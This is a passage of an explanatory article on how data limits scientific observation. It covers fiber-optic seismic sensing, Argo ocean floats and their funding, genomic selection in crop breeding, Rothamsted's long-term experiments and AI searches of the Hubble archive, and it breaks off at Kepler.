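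When a seismic wave stretches a section of the fiber, light from the far end of the section has slightly farther to travel than light from the near end. This shifts its phase, the point a light wave has reached in its cycle, by:

Δφ = 4π × 0.78 × n × L × ε/λ

Here L is the length of the section, ε is the strain (the fraction by which it stretches), λ is the laser's wavelength and n is the refractive index of the glass, about 1.47. The factor 0.78 corrects for how strain changes the glass's optical properties. If a 10-meter section stretches by one part in a billion, or 10 nanometers, the phase of a typical 1,550-nanometer infrared laser shifts by about 0.09 radians, or 5 degrees.

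A pulse takes half a millisecond to travel the length of a 50 km cable and back, so the interrogator can send up to 2,000 pulses a second without their echoes overlapping. With a measuring point every 10 m, the cable has 5,000 channels. At 200 samples a second and 4 bytes per sample, the channels together produce 4 megabytes a second, or about 346 gigabytes a day. No team could review that much data by hand, so DAS depends on automatic analysis far more than a traditional seismic station does.

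### Results on land and on the seafloor

Tieyuan Zhu and colleagues connected an interrogator to nearly 5 km of unused telecommunications fiber under Pennsylvania State University and recorded earthquakes, thunderstorms, mining blasts, traffic and footsteps. Ettore Biondi and colleagues used 100 km of fiber across California's Long Valley, the site of an enormous ancient volcanic eruption. They imaged the rock below by tracking how earthquake waves reached each part of the cable, and found a clear separation between the shallow hot-water system and the magma chamber about 12 km down.

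The seafloor has far fewer seismometers than land, so a cable adds more there. In a 2019 study, Nathaniel Lindsey and colleagues used 20 km of a research cable in Monterey Bay, California, while it was offline for four days of maintenance. They recorded a small earthquake, and the way its waves scattered revealed previously unmapped faults.

Longer recordings from the bay began in July 2022, using 52 km of cable with 10,245 channels. *Long-term marine acoustic and seismic monitoring using distributed acoustic sensing* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes DASNet, a neural network trained to search nearly four years of these data. DAS lacks the decades of labeled records that seismologists have from ordinary stations, so the researchers labeled a small set of signals by hand and trained the network on them. They then corrected its detections in new data and trained it again, repeating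 the cycle until the detections needed little correction.

DASNet found more than 620,000 events. More than 510,000 were calls of blue and fin whales, and seasonal and yearly changes in the calls agreed with records from underwater microphones. The rest included passing ships, local earthquakes and sound waves from earthquakes and eruptions as far away as the southwestern Pacific. For most types of signal, the network scored between 0.89 and 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed events and false detections. The test data came from the same cable, so the network might do worse on another one.

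The researchers used only the outermost 28% of the channels because the cable was much noisier in shallow water. DAS also responds mainly to stretching along the fiber, so waves that cross the cable at right angles may produce little signal.

Cables that cross oceans have amplifiers every 50 to 100 km or so, and the scattered light normally can't return through them, which limits DAS to the stretch nearest the shore. *Per-Span Microwave Frequency Fiber Interferometry in Subsea Cables* (2026) describes a method that measures each span between amplifiers separately. Since November 2025, the method has recorded tides, storms and two distant earthquakes, of magnitude 7.6 near Japan and 7.4 in Indonesia, on a cable in the northeast Atlantic. It reaches the deep ocean but loses most of the fine detail of DAS, because each measurement combines the effects along a whole span.

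### Amateur weather stations

Hobbyists and homeowners have installed hundreds of thousands of internet-connected weather stations. Norway's weather service has used temperature readings from such stations in its public forecasts since 2018. The readings help most where official stations are sparse.

Some owners mount the sensor on a sunny wall or leave it indoors. Weather services therefore compare each reading with those from nearby stations, after allowing for differences in altitude. If five stations report about 19 °C and a sixth nearby reports 27 °C, the software rejects the sixth reading. This check fails when most of the stations have the same fault. On a still, sunny afternoon, many poorly shaded sensors will read too high together, and the error can be detected only by comparison with a properly sited official station.

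### What better processing cannot supply

Phones can act as sensors only where there are people. Galderic Lastras, a geologist at the University of Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that many of the largest earthquakes start under the sea, and phones detect them only once the waves reach land. Seismometers on the seabed give Japan valuable extra seconds of warning. Fiber-optic cables reach some parts of the seabed, but they follow commercial routes, and oceanographers still rely on drifting floats to measure most of the deep ocean.

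Using many sensors can make up for random noise in each one. If 10,000 phones each had 100 times the noise of a seismometer, and all of them recorded the same motion, the average of their readings would match the seismometer. AI can bring phone networks closer to this ideal by learning how each phone's noise behaves and how waves change as they cross a city.

Android phones send a message only after they detect something like an earthquake. Weaker signals never leave the phone, so software on the servers can't recover them by averaging out the noise. The interrogator on a fiber-optic cable records continuously, so researchers can search its old data with methods invented later, if someone has paid to store the data.

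The owners of these systems decide who may use the data. Google keeps the phone measurements and sets the rules for sending alerts. Lastras contrasts this with official warnings from civil protection authorities. The BBC reported that details of the failure in Turkey took more than two years to become public. Cable operators can refuse or withdraw access, and governments may object to making recordings public if they reveal ship movements.

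The records are also too short for studying slow changes. The Android system's records go back only to 2021, and its sensors change whenever people replace their phones, so a rise in the number of small earthquakes detected could just mean that newer phones are more sensitive. Detecting changes in the inner core's rotation required 50 years of data. The continuous Monterey Bay record will reach that length only in 2072, and only if the cable, or a carefully matched replacement, is still in use.

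## Argo floats and the deep ocean

Fiber-optic cables cross only narrow strips of the seabed. Satellites observe little below the top few tens of meters of the ocean, as Dove, Forget and colleagues point out in *Argo at a Crossroads* (2026). This is because seawater absorbs so much light that almost none is left 200 meters down, and GPS signals fade within a few centimeters. Oceanographers therefore have to put a thermometer a kilometer down to measure the temperature there.

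Oceanographers used to measure the ocean's temperature and salinity mostly from ships. Argo, an international program that began in December 1999, uses about 4,000 drifting robots called floats. In 25 years its floats have collected more than three million profiles, each a series of these measurements at different depths. But most floats go no deeper than 2,000 meters, and about half of the ocean's volume lies below that.

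### A float's ten-day cycle

A float sinks and rises by changing its volume while its weight stays the same. At the surface, it pumps fluid from an external bladder into its body, according to the Government of Canada. This reduces its volume and makes it denser than the surrounding water, so it sinks to 1,000 meters.

The float drifts there for about nine days, sinks to 2,000 meters, and pumps fluid back into the bladder to rise. On the way up it measures temperature, pressure and electrical conductivity, from which software calculates salinity. At the surface it gets its position from GPS, sends its data to a satellite and receives new instructions.

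Nobody replaces a float's batteries, so their capacity limits how many profiles it can make. According to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Argo* (2026), the whole fleet runs on about 70 watts, which is less than 20 milliwatts per float. A float typically lasts six years, or about 220 cycles. Operators can order extra profiles, for example in the path of a hurricane, but these use energy the float would need later.

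Dove and colleagues estimate that a core Argo float profile, which covers only temperature and salinity, costs less than $250, while a profile from a ship costs more than $10,000. Profiles from biogeochemical floats, which also measure properties such as oxygen, nitrate and acidity, cost $800 to $900 each.

### A shortage of deep floats

The program's full design has 4,700 floats, including 1,200 deep floats that can reach 4,000 or 6,000 meters. The table compares the design with the floats active in spring 2025. The core figure is estimated by subtracting the other two groups from the total.

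| Type of float | Target | Active in spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 2,500 | About 3,200 |
| Biogeochemical | 1,000 | About 740 |
| Deep | 1,200 | About 200 |
| Total | 4,700 | About 4,100 |

The total is only about 600 floats short because there are more core floats than the design requires. Only about 400 of the biogeochemical floats had five or six of the planned sensors, according to the Argo Steering Team (2025), which coordinates the program.

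The number of deep floats has hardly changed. *Observing the full ocean volume using Deep Argo floats* (Zilberman, Thierry and colleagues, 2023) gives 197 for May 2023, and *Deep Argo's critical impact on climate change assessment and ocean reanalyses* (Thierry and Zilberman, 2025) gives 200. *GOOS Network OCG-16 Report* (Wijffels, King and Owens, 2025) describes the deep array as stalled at about 20% of its designed size.

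The ocean covers about 360 million square kilometers, so 1,200 deep floats would mean one for every 300,000 square kilometers, or a square about 550 km on a side. With 200 floats, each has to represent a square more than 1,300 km on a side. Researchers have also concentrated the floats in a few regions for testing, which leaves other deep basins with almost none.

In several southern basins, even this small array collected nearly as many deep profiles in under seven years as ships had in 70. The full array would make about 44,000 profiles a year. That is slightly more than the 43,357 that deep floats handled by the US data center had made in total by June 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA)'s *U.S. Argo Data Assembly Center (DAC) Monthly Metrics Report* (2026).

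In 2016, Damien Desbruyères and colleagues estimated from 35 years of ship data that the ocean below 2,000 meters was taking up 0.065 watts of heat per square meter of the Earth's surface, give or take 0.04. Zilberman and colleagues expect the full array to reduce that error to 0.006. If errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, a better method of analyzing the existing data would have to reduce the error as much as having about 44 times as much data would.

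### What limits the deep array

A deep float costs two to three times as much to buy as a core float. At 6,000 meters its pump works against three times the pressure at 2,000 meters, so it uses three times the energy to move the same volume of fluid. If deep floats last four years on average, operators need to deploy 300 a year to keep 1,200 working. The United States operates more than half of the deep floats but deployed only 22 in the year before the steering team's April 2025 meeting. With a four-year lifespan, that rate would sustain 88 floats.

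The full array would still be cheap compared with a large space telescope. At $250 a profile, a core float costs about $55,000 over its lifetime. If a deep float costs three times that, deploying 300 a year would cost about $50 million. The Roman telescope's $4.3 billion would pay for more than 80 years of these deployments.

Deep water changes so slowly that the sensors must be extremely accurate. The accuracy target is 0.001 °C for temperature, and the salinity target is five times stricter than for core floats. Sensors can drift over the years, and operators recover few floats to recalibrate them, so researchers compare the floats' profiles with accurate measurements from research ships. Some core floats have drifted toward readings that are too salty, which partly explains why the estimated contributions to sea level rise stopped matching the measured total after 2015.

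Ships also put the floats in the water. According to King, Wijffels and Owens in *Argo*, coverage is thin in the western Indian Ocean because ships avoid conflict zones. About 10% of floats fail in their first year, and floats launched from ships on other voyages fail more often than those launched from ships chartered for the purpose.

AI could help with some of this. The centers that process the data are short of staff, and China's team told the steering team that data management makes it very difficult to deploy new biogeochemical floats. Software could take over much of the work of checking the data, and engineers could use AI to work out why floats fail early. Argo would still need ships to deploy floats and money to build more of them.

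### Funding in 2026

The United States funds about half of Argo. NOAA's research office pays for most US core and deep floats, and the Trump administration proposed eliminating that office in fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026). The request also includes "significant reductions" to Argo, according to another Congressional Research Service report. Congress kept the office in 2026 despite a similar proposal. In July a House committee backed keeping it again, with 2% less money, but the Senate had not yet introduced a bill.

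Loss of funding is a more immediate problem for the biogeochemical floats. A five-year National Science Foundation grant for 500 of them has expired, and the program's leaders had waited more than 20 months for a decision on new funding, according to the advocacy group Protect Our Winters' *Funding Uncertainty Threatens to Sink Critical Ocean Research*. In August 2026, Kay and Murga reported in *San Diego researchers are about to lose a way to track climate* that federal funding for the float program at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography was about to end.

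In 2025 the steering team expected other countries to acquire about 61 biogeochemical floats in 2027. If each float lasts five years, acquiring that many every year would keep about 300 in operation. *These Ocean Floats Offer Unique Early-Warning Capabilities. We Shouldn't Let Them Go* (Bif and Jones, 2026) argues for keeping the network, partly because it can track how this year's El Niño is changing the nutrients that fisheries depend on.

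Europe may make up some of the loss. The European Union announced in June that it would spend $107 million on an ocean monitoring program called OceanEye, according to the Daily Herald. But the number of active European floats has fallen steadily since about 2020, according to *Changes in funding could tank quality of ocean heat content data* in Eos.

The same article describes an experiment in which Yujing Zhu, Lijing Cheng and colleagues removed data from the global ocean observing system, which includes Argo, and recalculated how fast the ocean is warming. Removing a random 20% of the observations raised the error in the annual rate by about 33%, compared with the 12% expected if the errors in the observations were independent. Removing 80% raised it by 97%. Removing all the US data, only a little over half of the observations, raised it by 163%. US instruments provide crucial coverage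 of the Arctic and the tropics.

The US fleet shrank only slightly, from 2,328 active floats in May 2025 to 2,302 in June 2026. Floats keep working for years after funding stops, so the effect of a cut appears slowly. If the United States stopped deploying floats altogether, it would lose roughly 400 a year.

### Estimating deep water from the surface

Satellites record some information about deeper water. Water expands as it warms, so the sea surface stands slightly higher above warm water, and satellites can measure its height by radar. Researchers can train a neural network on places with both satellite data and float profiles, then use it to estimate temperatures below the surface elsewhere.

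In 2004, M. M. Ali and colleagues used a year of data from a mooring in the Arabian Sea to test an early neural network that estimated the temperature below the surface from the surface temperature, sea height, wind and heat flow. Half of its estimates were within 0.5 °C of the measured temperature, and 90% within 1 °C. More recent networks typically have their largest errors, roughly 0.5 to 1 °C, around 100 meters down, where temperature falls quickly with depth. Below 1,000 meters the errors are usually around 0.1 °C or less.

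The small errors at depth are misleading, because the water there varies so little that guessing the long-term average would also give a small error. Oceanographers want to know how that average is changing, and the changes are tiny. Using Deep Argo floats, Gregory Johnson and colleagues found in 2019 that water near the bottom of the Southwest Pacific was warming by about 0.003 °C a year. At that rate, the water would take more than 30 years to warm by 0.1 °C.

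Warming the bottom kilometer of the ocean by 0.003 °C raises the sea surface by about half a millimeter, while passing eddies can raise or lower it by 10 cm or more. A slight warming at 500 meters could produce the same half-millimeter rise, so no algorithm can determine which depth warmed from the surface height alone.

Averaging over the whole globe removes most of the effect of eddies. Researchers can then start with the total rise in sea level and subtract both the water added from land, which satellites measure through its gravity, and the expansion that Argo measures in the top 2,000 meters. The remainder should be the expansion of the deep ocean, but it includes the errors in all three measurements. For 2005 to 2015, the uncertainty in the total rise alone was 2.5 mm a decade. Ship measurements already give the deep ocean's expansion to within about 0.73 mm a decade, and Zilberman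 and colleagues expect the full deep array to reduce that uncertainty to 0.1 mm a decade.

Inference works better when some of the data come from inside the ocean. In 2023 Jonathan Sharp and colleagues used machine learning to map oxygen down to 2,000 meters from Argo's temperature and salinity data. Other methods estimate nutrients from temperature, salinity and oxygen. Cheap floats can therefore supply some of the same information as expensive ones. But researchers still need direct chemical measurements to train these methods and to notice when the relationships between the variables change.

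Reanalyses also use a physical model to estimate conditions in unmeasured water. Where observations are scarce, the result depends mostly on the model. In 2017, Matthew Palmer and colleagues compared a group of ocean reanalyses and found that they agreed well on where the top 300 meters had warmed or cooled between 1997 and 2009, but less well on deeper water.

Zilberman and colleagues add that the temperature and salinity in models of the deep ocean gradually drift away from reality. Pulling a model back toward specified deep conditions has still left discrepancies with observations. AI might help researchers build models that drift less, but they would need deep measurements to confirm the improvement.

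### Why a gap cannot be filled later

Oceanographers cannot go back to measure last year's ocean, whereas astronomers who miss a galaxy this year can usually observe it unchanged next year. After a ten-year gap in measurements, oceanographers could find out how much the deep water had warmed, but not when it warmed or whether it had cooled in between. In the subpolar North Atlantic, for example, a layer of deep water switched from warming to cooling in the mid-2010s. Surveys only at the start and end of a ten-year gap spanning that switch would have missed it. An AI system could fill in plausible values for the missing years, but it would base them on measurements from other times and places.

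A gap also makes it harder to join the records on either side. If the new sensors read 0.01 °C higher than the old ones, the difference would look like three years of warming in the deep Southwest Pacific. Dove and colleagues recommend measuring such differences by running old and new sensors at the same time, which is impossible if the old floats have already stopped working. Ship measurements could provide a common reference, but only along the ships' routes.

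The cost of a break can be calculated for a simple case. Suppose that floats make n measurements a year for T years, with independent errors. The error in a steady trend is then proportional to:

1/√(n × T³)

Doubling the length of the record reduces the error in the trend by a factor of about 2.8. Getting the same improvement without a longer record would take eight times as many floats. If an unknown offset splits a 20-year record into two 10-year halves, researchers can average the trends from the two halves, but the error is twice that of an unbroken record. Making up for it would have taken four times as many floats throughout the 20 years.

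## Crop trials and the growing season

Plant breeders, like oceanographers, cannot go back and collect data from a year they missed. Most field crops give one harvest a year, or two in warm places with irrigation. Conventional breeding usually takes 8 to 10 years from the first cross between two parent plants to the release of a new variety, according to *Novel Plant Breeding Techniques Shake Hands with Cereals to Increase Production*. Breeders can wait for fewer harvests by predicting a plant's yield from its DNA while it is still a seedling.

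### Separating a variety from its weather

Farmers want to know how a variety will do on their land in future years, and its yield in a single plot is a poor guide. Genomes to Fields, a collaboration of mostly American researchers, has grown thousands of maize hybrids at dozens of sites since 2014. Potze, van Eeuwijk and Athanasiadis (2026) analysed the variation in the project's yields up to 2021 in *Structured multimodal deep learning improves genomic prediction in future environments*. The site, the year and the combination of the two accounted for 59.5% of the variation, while consistent differences between hybrids accounted for only 5.2%. Another 9.2% arose because hybrids ranked differently at different sites or in different years, which breeders call genotype-by-environment interaction. The remaining 26.2% was unexplained variation between plots.

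Breeders can cancel out the large effect of site and year by growing all the varieties side by side. They can reduce the effects of interaction and plot noise only by averaging over more trials. With S sites, Y years and two plots of each hybrid at every site, these percentages imply that the genetic share of the variation between hybrids' average yields is:

5.2 / (5.2 + 1.8/S + 1.4/Y + 6.0/(S × Y) + 26.2/(2 × S × Y))

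The square root of this share is the accuracy of the trial, meaning the correlation between the hybrids' average yields and their true worth.

| Sites | Years | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.90 |

Extra sites can therefore make up for much of the shortage of seasons, but a trial in a single year cannot exceed 0.89, because some hybrids happen to suit that year's weather at every site. The estimate of this effect is uncertain because it comes from only eight years. Some sites are also more informative than others. In *Rapid Cycling Genomic Selection in a Multiparental Tropical Maize Population*, genetic differences explained 48% of the variation in yield at one Mexican site and 19% at another.

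### From first cross to released variety

A wheat or barley breeder crosses two parents and then lets the offspring pollinate themselves for several generations. Each generation halves the share of genes for which a plant carries two different versions. After five generations about 3% of the original differences remain, and the line breeds nearly true. In the field this takes five years. The breeder then tests the lines at a few sites, discards the worst, and tests the rest at more sites in later years.

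In Britain and the European Union, officials must also test a new variety of a major crop, normally over two seasons, before anyone may sell its seed. They check that it differs from existing varieties, that its plants are uniform and stable, and that it offers growers or users some improvement. The United States has no such requirement, but seed companies still run trials over several years because farmers want evidence before they switch.

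### The breeder's equation

Breeders estimate their rate of progress with a formula that Cobb, Juma and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the rate of genetic gain in public-sector plant breeding programs*, trace to the geneticist Jay Lush:

yearly gain = i × r × σ / L

The selection intensity, i, measures how strictly the breeder selects, as the number of standard deviations by which the chosen plants exceed the average of all the candidates. Choosing the best 10% gives an i of about 1.75. The accuracy, r, is the correlation between the breeder's estimates and the plants' true value as parents. σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true values, which is zero if they are all genetically alike. L is the length of a breeding cycle in years, from one round of crosses to the next.

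Suppose i is 1.75 and σ is 1. A breeder who selects by field trials might have a five-year cycle and an accuracy of 0.7, about that of the five-site trial in the table. The yearly gain is then 1.75 × 0.7 / 5, or 0.245.

Genomic selection shortens the breeding cycle. Breeders first measure the yields of a training population, often a thousand or more plants or lines, and read each one's DNA at thousands of points called markers. A statistical model then estimates each marker's effect on yield. Breeders can read a seedling's markers, add up the estimated effects, and cross the most promising seedlings as soon as they flower. If the accuracy is 0.5 and the cycle takes two years, the yearly gain is 1.75 × 0.5 / 2, or 0.44, about 1.8 times the gain from field selection.

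Better analysis of the field trials could not close this gap, because even with perfect accuracy a five-year cycle would give a gain of only 0.35. In this example, genomic selection is the faster method unless its accuracy falls below 0.28.

### Why the predictions get worse

A model that predicts yield from DNA markers loses accuracy over generations because most markers do not affect yield themselves. They are useful for prediction because they lie near genes that affect yield, and plants tend to inherit neighboring stretches of DNA together. But chromosomes exchange segments in every generation, so some plants inherit the marker without the useful gene. If this separates a marker and a gene 5% of the time, the association between them shrinks by 5% per generation under random mating, leaving about 60% of its original strength after ten generations.

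*Evaluating Methods of Updating Training Data in Long-Term Genomewide Selection* describes simulations in which prediction accuracy collapsed unless breeders kept adding new field data. The most practical remedy was to test the lines with the highest predicted yields, which breeders want to test anyway, and add the results to the training data.

Retraining solves the problem only temporarily. In the simulations of *Optimizing self-pollinated crop breeding employing genomic selection*, accuracy became very low after 10 to 12 cycles, even with updates. The simulated breeders had selected so strictly among close relatives that little genetic variation remained. In the equation, both r and σ had shrunk. Bringing in outside parents restores variation, but the model then needs field data on their descendants too.

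### Gains measured in the field

The best test of genomic selection is to grow the original parents and their selected descendants side by side. Dreisigacker, Pérez-Rodríguez and colleagues did this at the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center in Mexico (*Results from rapid-cycle recurrent genomic selection in spring bread wheat*, 2023). They trained a model on 1,609 wheat lines, chose 60 as parents, and ran three rounds of crossing in a greenhouse without updating the model. Then they grew lines from every round at one site for two seasons. The table gives the average yields in tonnes per hectare.

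| Lines | 2020–2021 | 2021–2022 | Both seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original parents | 6.11 | 7.65 | 6.88 |
| Round 1 | 7.58 | 7.26 | 7.42 |
| Round 2 | 7.60 | 7.45 | 7.52 |
| Round 3 | 7.73 | 7.73 | 7.73 |

Over both seasons, the third round yielded 12.3% more than the parents. The program took five years, so the gain was about 0.17 tonnes per hectare a year. Decades of conventional wheat breeding had achieved at most 0.035 a year in trials at the same station, though a gain is harder to sustain for 50 years than for five.

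Almost all of the difference comes from the first season, when the third round beat the parents by 27%. In the second season it beat them by 1%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also tested only 17 of the 60 parents. With only one season's data, they could have concluded that the method worked very well or that it didn't work at all, depending on the year.

Results in maize also depend on conditions. *Genetic gains with rapid‐cycle genomic selection for combined drought and waterlogging tolerance* reports gains of 8.4% and 9.7% per cycle in two tropical populations under drought, but less than 1% from the first cycle to the third when the plants had enough water. This roughly matches what the breeders had selected for, which was tolerance of drought and waterlogging.

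There is less evidence from whole breeding programs. *Accelerated breeding modernization* reports that field validation remains limited in rice, and *A Comparison of the Adoption of Genomic Selection Across Different Breeding Institutions* finds that genomic selection's effect on yearly yield gains is harder to establish in crops than in dairy cattle. Cattle breeders used to wait years for a bull's daughters to produce milk. In 2016, Adriana García-Ruiz and colleagues reported that genomic selection had cut the generation time for the most important American Holstein bulls from about seven years to less than two and a half.

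### Winter nurseries and speed breeding

Breeders can also fit more generations into a year. In the 1940s the American agronomist Norman Borlaug began moving wheat between two regions of Mexico with different growing seasons, which gave him two generations a year. Companies now do the same with winter nurseries in places such as Chile and Puerto Rico. Speed breeding adds more generations by growing plants indoors, under lamps lit for about 22 hours a day, and harvesting the seed early. *Faster, Smarter, Precise*, a 2026 review, gives four to seven generations a year for cool-season legumes and cereals such as wheat and barley, compared with two or three using winter nurseries and one in the field.

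These methods speed up the generations of self-pollination but not the yield trials, because a plant's yield under lamps poorly predicts its yield in a field. In *Simulations of rate of genetic gain in dry bean breeding programs*, speed breeding shortens the first four years of an eight-year cycle to one and leaves the other four unchanged, so the cycle takes five years.

A shortage of seed can cancel even this saving. A large barley trial may need 30,000 to 80,000 seeds of each line, while speed breeding produces only a few per plant. To produce more, Marenkova, Igonin and colleagues (2026), in *Off-season seed multiplication in spring barley*, grew barley to full maturity indoors over a Moscow winter. With plenty of light and space, single plants produced on average 553 to 1,562 seeds, depending on the lamps and pot size, compared with 30 to 120 in a field. At the best rate, 1.3 to 3.3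 square meters of growing space could supply a trial. They estimate that combining this method with faster generations could save up to two years, but their evidence comes from 24 pots and two varieties.

If everything went well, a barley breeder could spend one year producing uniform lines, a winter multiplying the seed, two seasons on company trials and two on official ones. That is about six years in total, including four seasons of field testing. AI could shorten the testing only if officials and farmers accepted predictions in place of some harvests.

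### The Genomes to Fields competition

Genomes to Fields tested how good such predictions are in a public competition in the winter of 2022–2023, described in *Global Genotype by Environment Prediction Competition* (Washburn, Varela and colleagues, 2024). Teams received yields from 217 environments, each a site in a particular year, along with data on DNA, soil and weather. They had to predict the yields of 548 hybrids in 26 new environments in 2022. Only 43 of the hybrids had appeared in earlier trials.

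Thirty teams submitted predictions. The winners, from the seed company Corteva, averaged two fairly traditional statistical models. Their typical error over all the plots was 2.46 tonnes per hectare, about a quarter of the average yield. The second-place team used no genetic data directly. It did well because a model can achieve most of the possible reduction in error by predicting which sites will have good harvests, even with no information about the hybrids.

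That is of little use to a breeder, who needs to know which hybrids will do best at a given site. The last column of the table therefore matters most, because it gives the average correlation between predicted and actual yields within each environment.

| Model | Error (tonnes per hectare) | Overall correlation | Correlation within environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition winner | 2.46 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
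| Standard linear model | 2.90 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| SINN (2026) | 2.40 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| MixINN (2026) | 2.46 | 0.61 | 0.41 |

Potze and colleagues trained SINN, a neural network, separately on the effects of genes, environments and their interaction. They also developed *MixINN* (Potze, van Eeuwijk and Athanasiadis, 2026), which first uses breeders' statistical methods to remove noise from the training data. In the 2022 trials, the hybrids that MixINN ranked in the top 20% yielded 5.8% more than average, compared with about 5.0% for hybrids picked by the linear model. The researchers did not breed a next generation, so they have not shown that the advantage would last.

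Other recent results fit this pattern. *LSTM-attention-guided graph neural networks for integrated genotype–Environment modeling in maize yield prediction* (2026) describes a network that reduced the overall error on the competition's data to 2.21 and raised the overall correlation to 0.69, but both figures depend heavily on predicting the sites. *Selection-aware metrics provide complementary decision-level information in plant genomic prediction* (2026) compared methods by training them in one of five maize environments and testing them in another. The best machine learning model reached an average correlation of 0.408, compared with 0.402 for a simple linear model.

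Potze and colleagues think the main obstacle is a shortage of environments. Their network had more than 100,000 plots to learn from about how hybrids respond to conditions, but the plots came from the same 217 environments. Neural networks typically need thousands of independent samples or more to outperform other methods. In new environments, the network's predictions of the interaction had a correlation of 0.07 with the measured values. Because of plot noise, even a perfect model would have reached only about 0.51.

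The collection is growing slowly. The training data for the next competition covered 272 environments, 55 more than two years earlier (Chen, Washburn and colleagues, 2026, *Genomes to fields 2024 maize genotype by environment prediction competition*). At that rate, the collection will reach 1,000 environments around 2050. The researchers could reach that number sooner by using many more sites and growing fewer hybrids at each.

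More sites may not be enough, though. Potze and colleagues also tested SINN on 2,382 Chinese maize trials, about ten times as many, and its correlation within environments was only 0.30. Those trials covered only 260 varieties and seven years, and they lacked soil data.

The test was also easier than a breeder's real task in one respect, because teams received weather data for the whole 2022 season, whereas a breeder has to choose varieties before knowing the summer's weather.

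### Drones and satellites

A drone can photograph hundreds of plots in one flight and record the height, leaf cover and temperature of the plants. Breeders can repeat the flight every week and assess lines that have too little seed for a yield trial. The images can also show patches of poor soil or missing plants, which account for some of the unexplained variation between plots.

According to the formula for trial accuracy, halving the plot noise in a one-year trial at five sites would raise accuracy from 0.69 to 0.74, and removing the noise would raise it to 0.80. The remaining error comes from how the hybrids responded to those five sites in that year, which a sharper camera would not change.

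Satellite images can be too coarse for small plots. The wheat plots in Mexico measured 2.8 by 1.6 meters, while the daily images from Planet's satellites resolve details of about 3.4 meters. Sharper images can work for larger plots. *Enhancing yield prediction from plot-level satellite imagery* describes a neural network that compresses each image of a maize plot into 13 numbers, six for the variety, six for the environment and one for the plot. The network then predicts yield from these numbers.

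Satellites may be more useful for observing ordinary farms, which cover far more soils and climates than any trial network. Potze and colleagues cite earlier work in which neural networks predicted yields better after training on many additional environments, even with poor yield data. Researchers would need to know which variety each farmer had planted, and they would still get only one new season a year.

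### Rothamsted

Some questions in crop science take much longer to answer than a breeding program takes to run. John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert began a wheat experiment in 1843 at Rothamsted, a research station north of London, to compare manure with chemical fertilizers. Their successors still run it, on a field called Broadbalk. In another Rothamsted field, some plots received manure every year from 1852 to 1871 and none afterwards. More than a century later, the soil in those plots still contained more organic matter than soil that had never received manure.

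Soil carbon changes so slowly that short experiments can easily miss the change. Suppose a field's topsoil holds 50 tonnes of carbon per hectare, a new farming method adds 0.2 tonnes a year, and the sampling error is 2.5 tonnes. The gain would take more than 12 years to equal the error. Taking 100 times as many samples would cut the random error to a tenth and the wait to about 15 months. But nobody would know yet whether the soil would keep gaining carbon for 20 years or 100, which determines how much it can store.

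Trials of crop rotations also have a minimum length. A five-year rotation takes ten years to complete twice, and its effects on soil and disease may build up over several rounds. Since 1968, Rothamsted's scientists have grown some of Broadbalk's wheat in rotation with other crops and some continuously. The rotation helps the wheat avoid take-all, a fungal root disease that builds up when wheat follows wheat.

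The Broadbalk experiment has weaknesses that its long duration does not fix. It covers one field with one history of weather, and Lawes and Gilbert gave each treatment a single long strip, so a difference between strips could partly reflect the soil. In 1919 Rothamsted hired the statistician Ronald Fisher to analyze its decades of records. He went on to develop the randomized, repeated plots that breeders use today.

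Rothamsted has also kept about 300,000 samples of crops and soils, which later scientists have analyzed with methods that did not exist when the samples were taken. In 2005 Sarah Bearchell and colleagues measured the DNA of two wheat fungi in Broadbalk samples going back to 1844. The balance between the two fungi closely followed Britain's sulfur dioxide emissions over some 160 years.

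## Archives and alerts: when analysis is the bottleneck

Many archives, like Rothamsted's stored samples, contain discoveries that nobody has had time to look for. AI can search an archive quickly, but researchers need new observations to understand some of what it finds.

### A search of the Hubble archive

Astronomers have to apply to use the Hubble Space Telescope, and they usually study only the object they asked for. Its images also show thousands of other galaxies in the background. In *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts from the Hubble Legacy*, O'Ryan and Gómez (2025) searched 99.6 million small cutouts from these images for anomalies, meaning objects with unusual shapes. A person looking at one cutout per second, without a break, would need more than three years. The researchers' neural network, AnomalyMatch, took two and a half days.

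The researchers started with only three examples, all of them planet-forming disks of dust seen edge-on, which look a little like hamburgers. AnomalyMatch also learns from unlabeled images. It classifies a slightly altered copy of an image and, if its confidence is high, learns to give the same answer for a heavily altered copy. The researchers then labeled the highest-scoring images and retrained the network. They also found colliding galaxies and other oddities, which they added to the examples. The final training set had 1,400 labeled images, 375 of them anomalies.

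After the full search, they inspected the 5,000 cutouts with the highest scores. Many were duplicates, which left 1,339 different objects. The table gives the main types and how many of each had not appeared in earlier publications.

| Type | Found | Not in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Merging or interacting galaxies | 629 | 417 |
| Galaxies with other odd shapes | 164 | 104 |
| Gravitational lenses | 140 | 86 |
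| Objects that fit no category | 43 | 43 |
| Jellyfish galaxies, which trail long streams of gas | 35 | 18 |
| Edge-on planet-forming disks | 2 | 0 |
| Ordinary objects (false alarms) | 163 | 103 |

ESA/Hubble's *Researchers discover hundreds of cosmic anomalies with help from AI* (2026) reports more than 1,300 true anomalies, but removing the false alarms leaves 1,176. About 750 of these (roughly 64%) were new.

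The search found no new planet-forming disks, its original target. Such disks are rare, and Hubble seldom photographs one by accident, so most of those in its archive are there because an astronomer already knew about them. The new gravitational lenses are only candidates. In a gravitational lens, one galaxy's gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into an arc. Spiral arms can look similar, so astronomers will need models or further observations to confirm the lenses.

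### Planets in old Kepler data

NASA's Kepler telescope monitored about 200,000 stars between 2009 and 2013 for the slight dimming that occurs when a planet passes in front of its star. A Jupiter-sized planet blocks about 1% of the light of a Sun-like star, and an Earth-sized planet blocks less than 0.01%. Pairs of stars and detector faults can produce similar signals.

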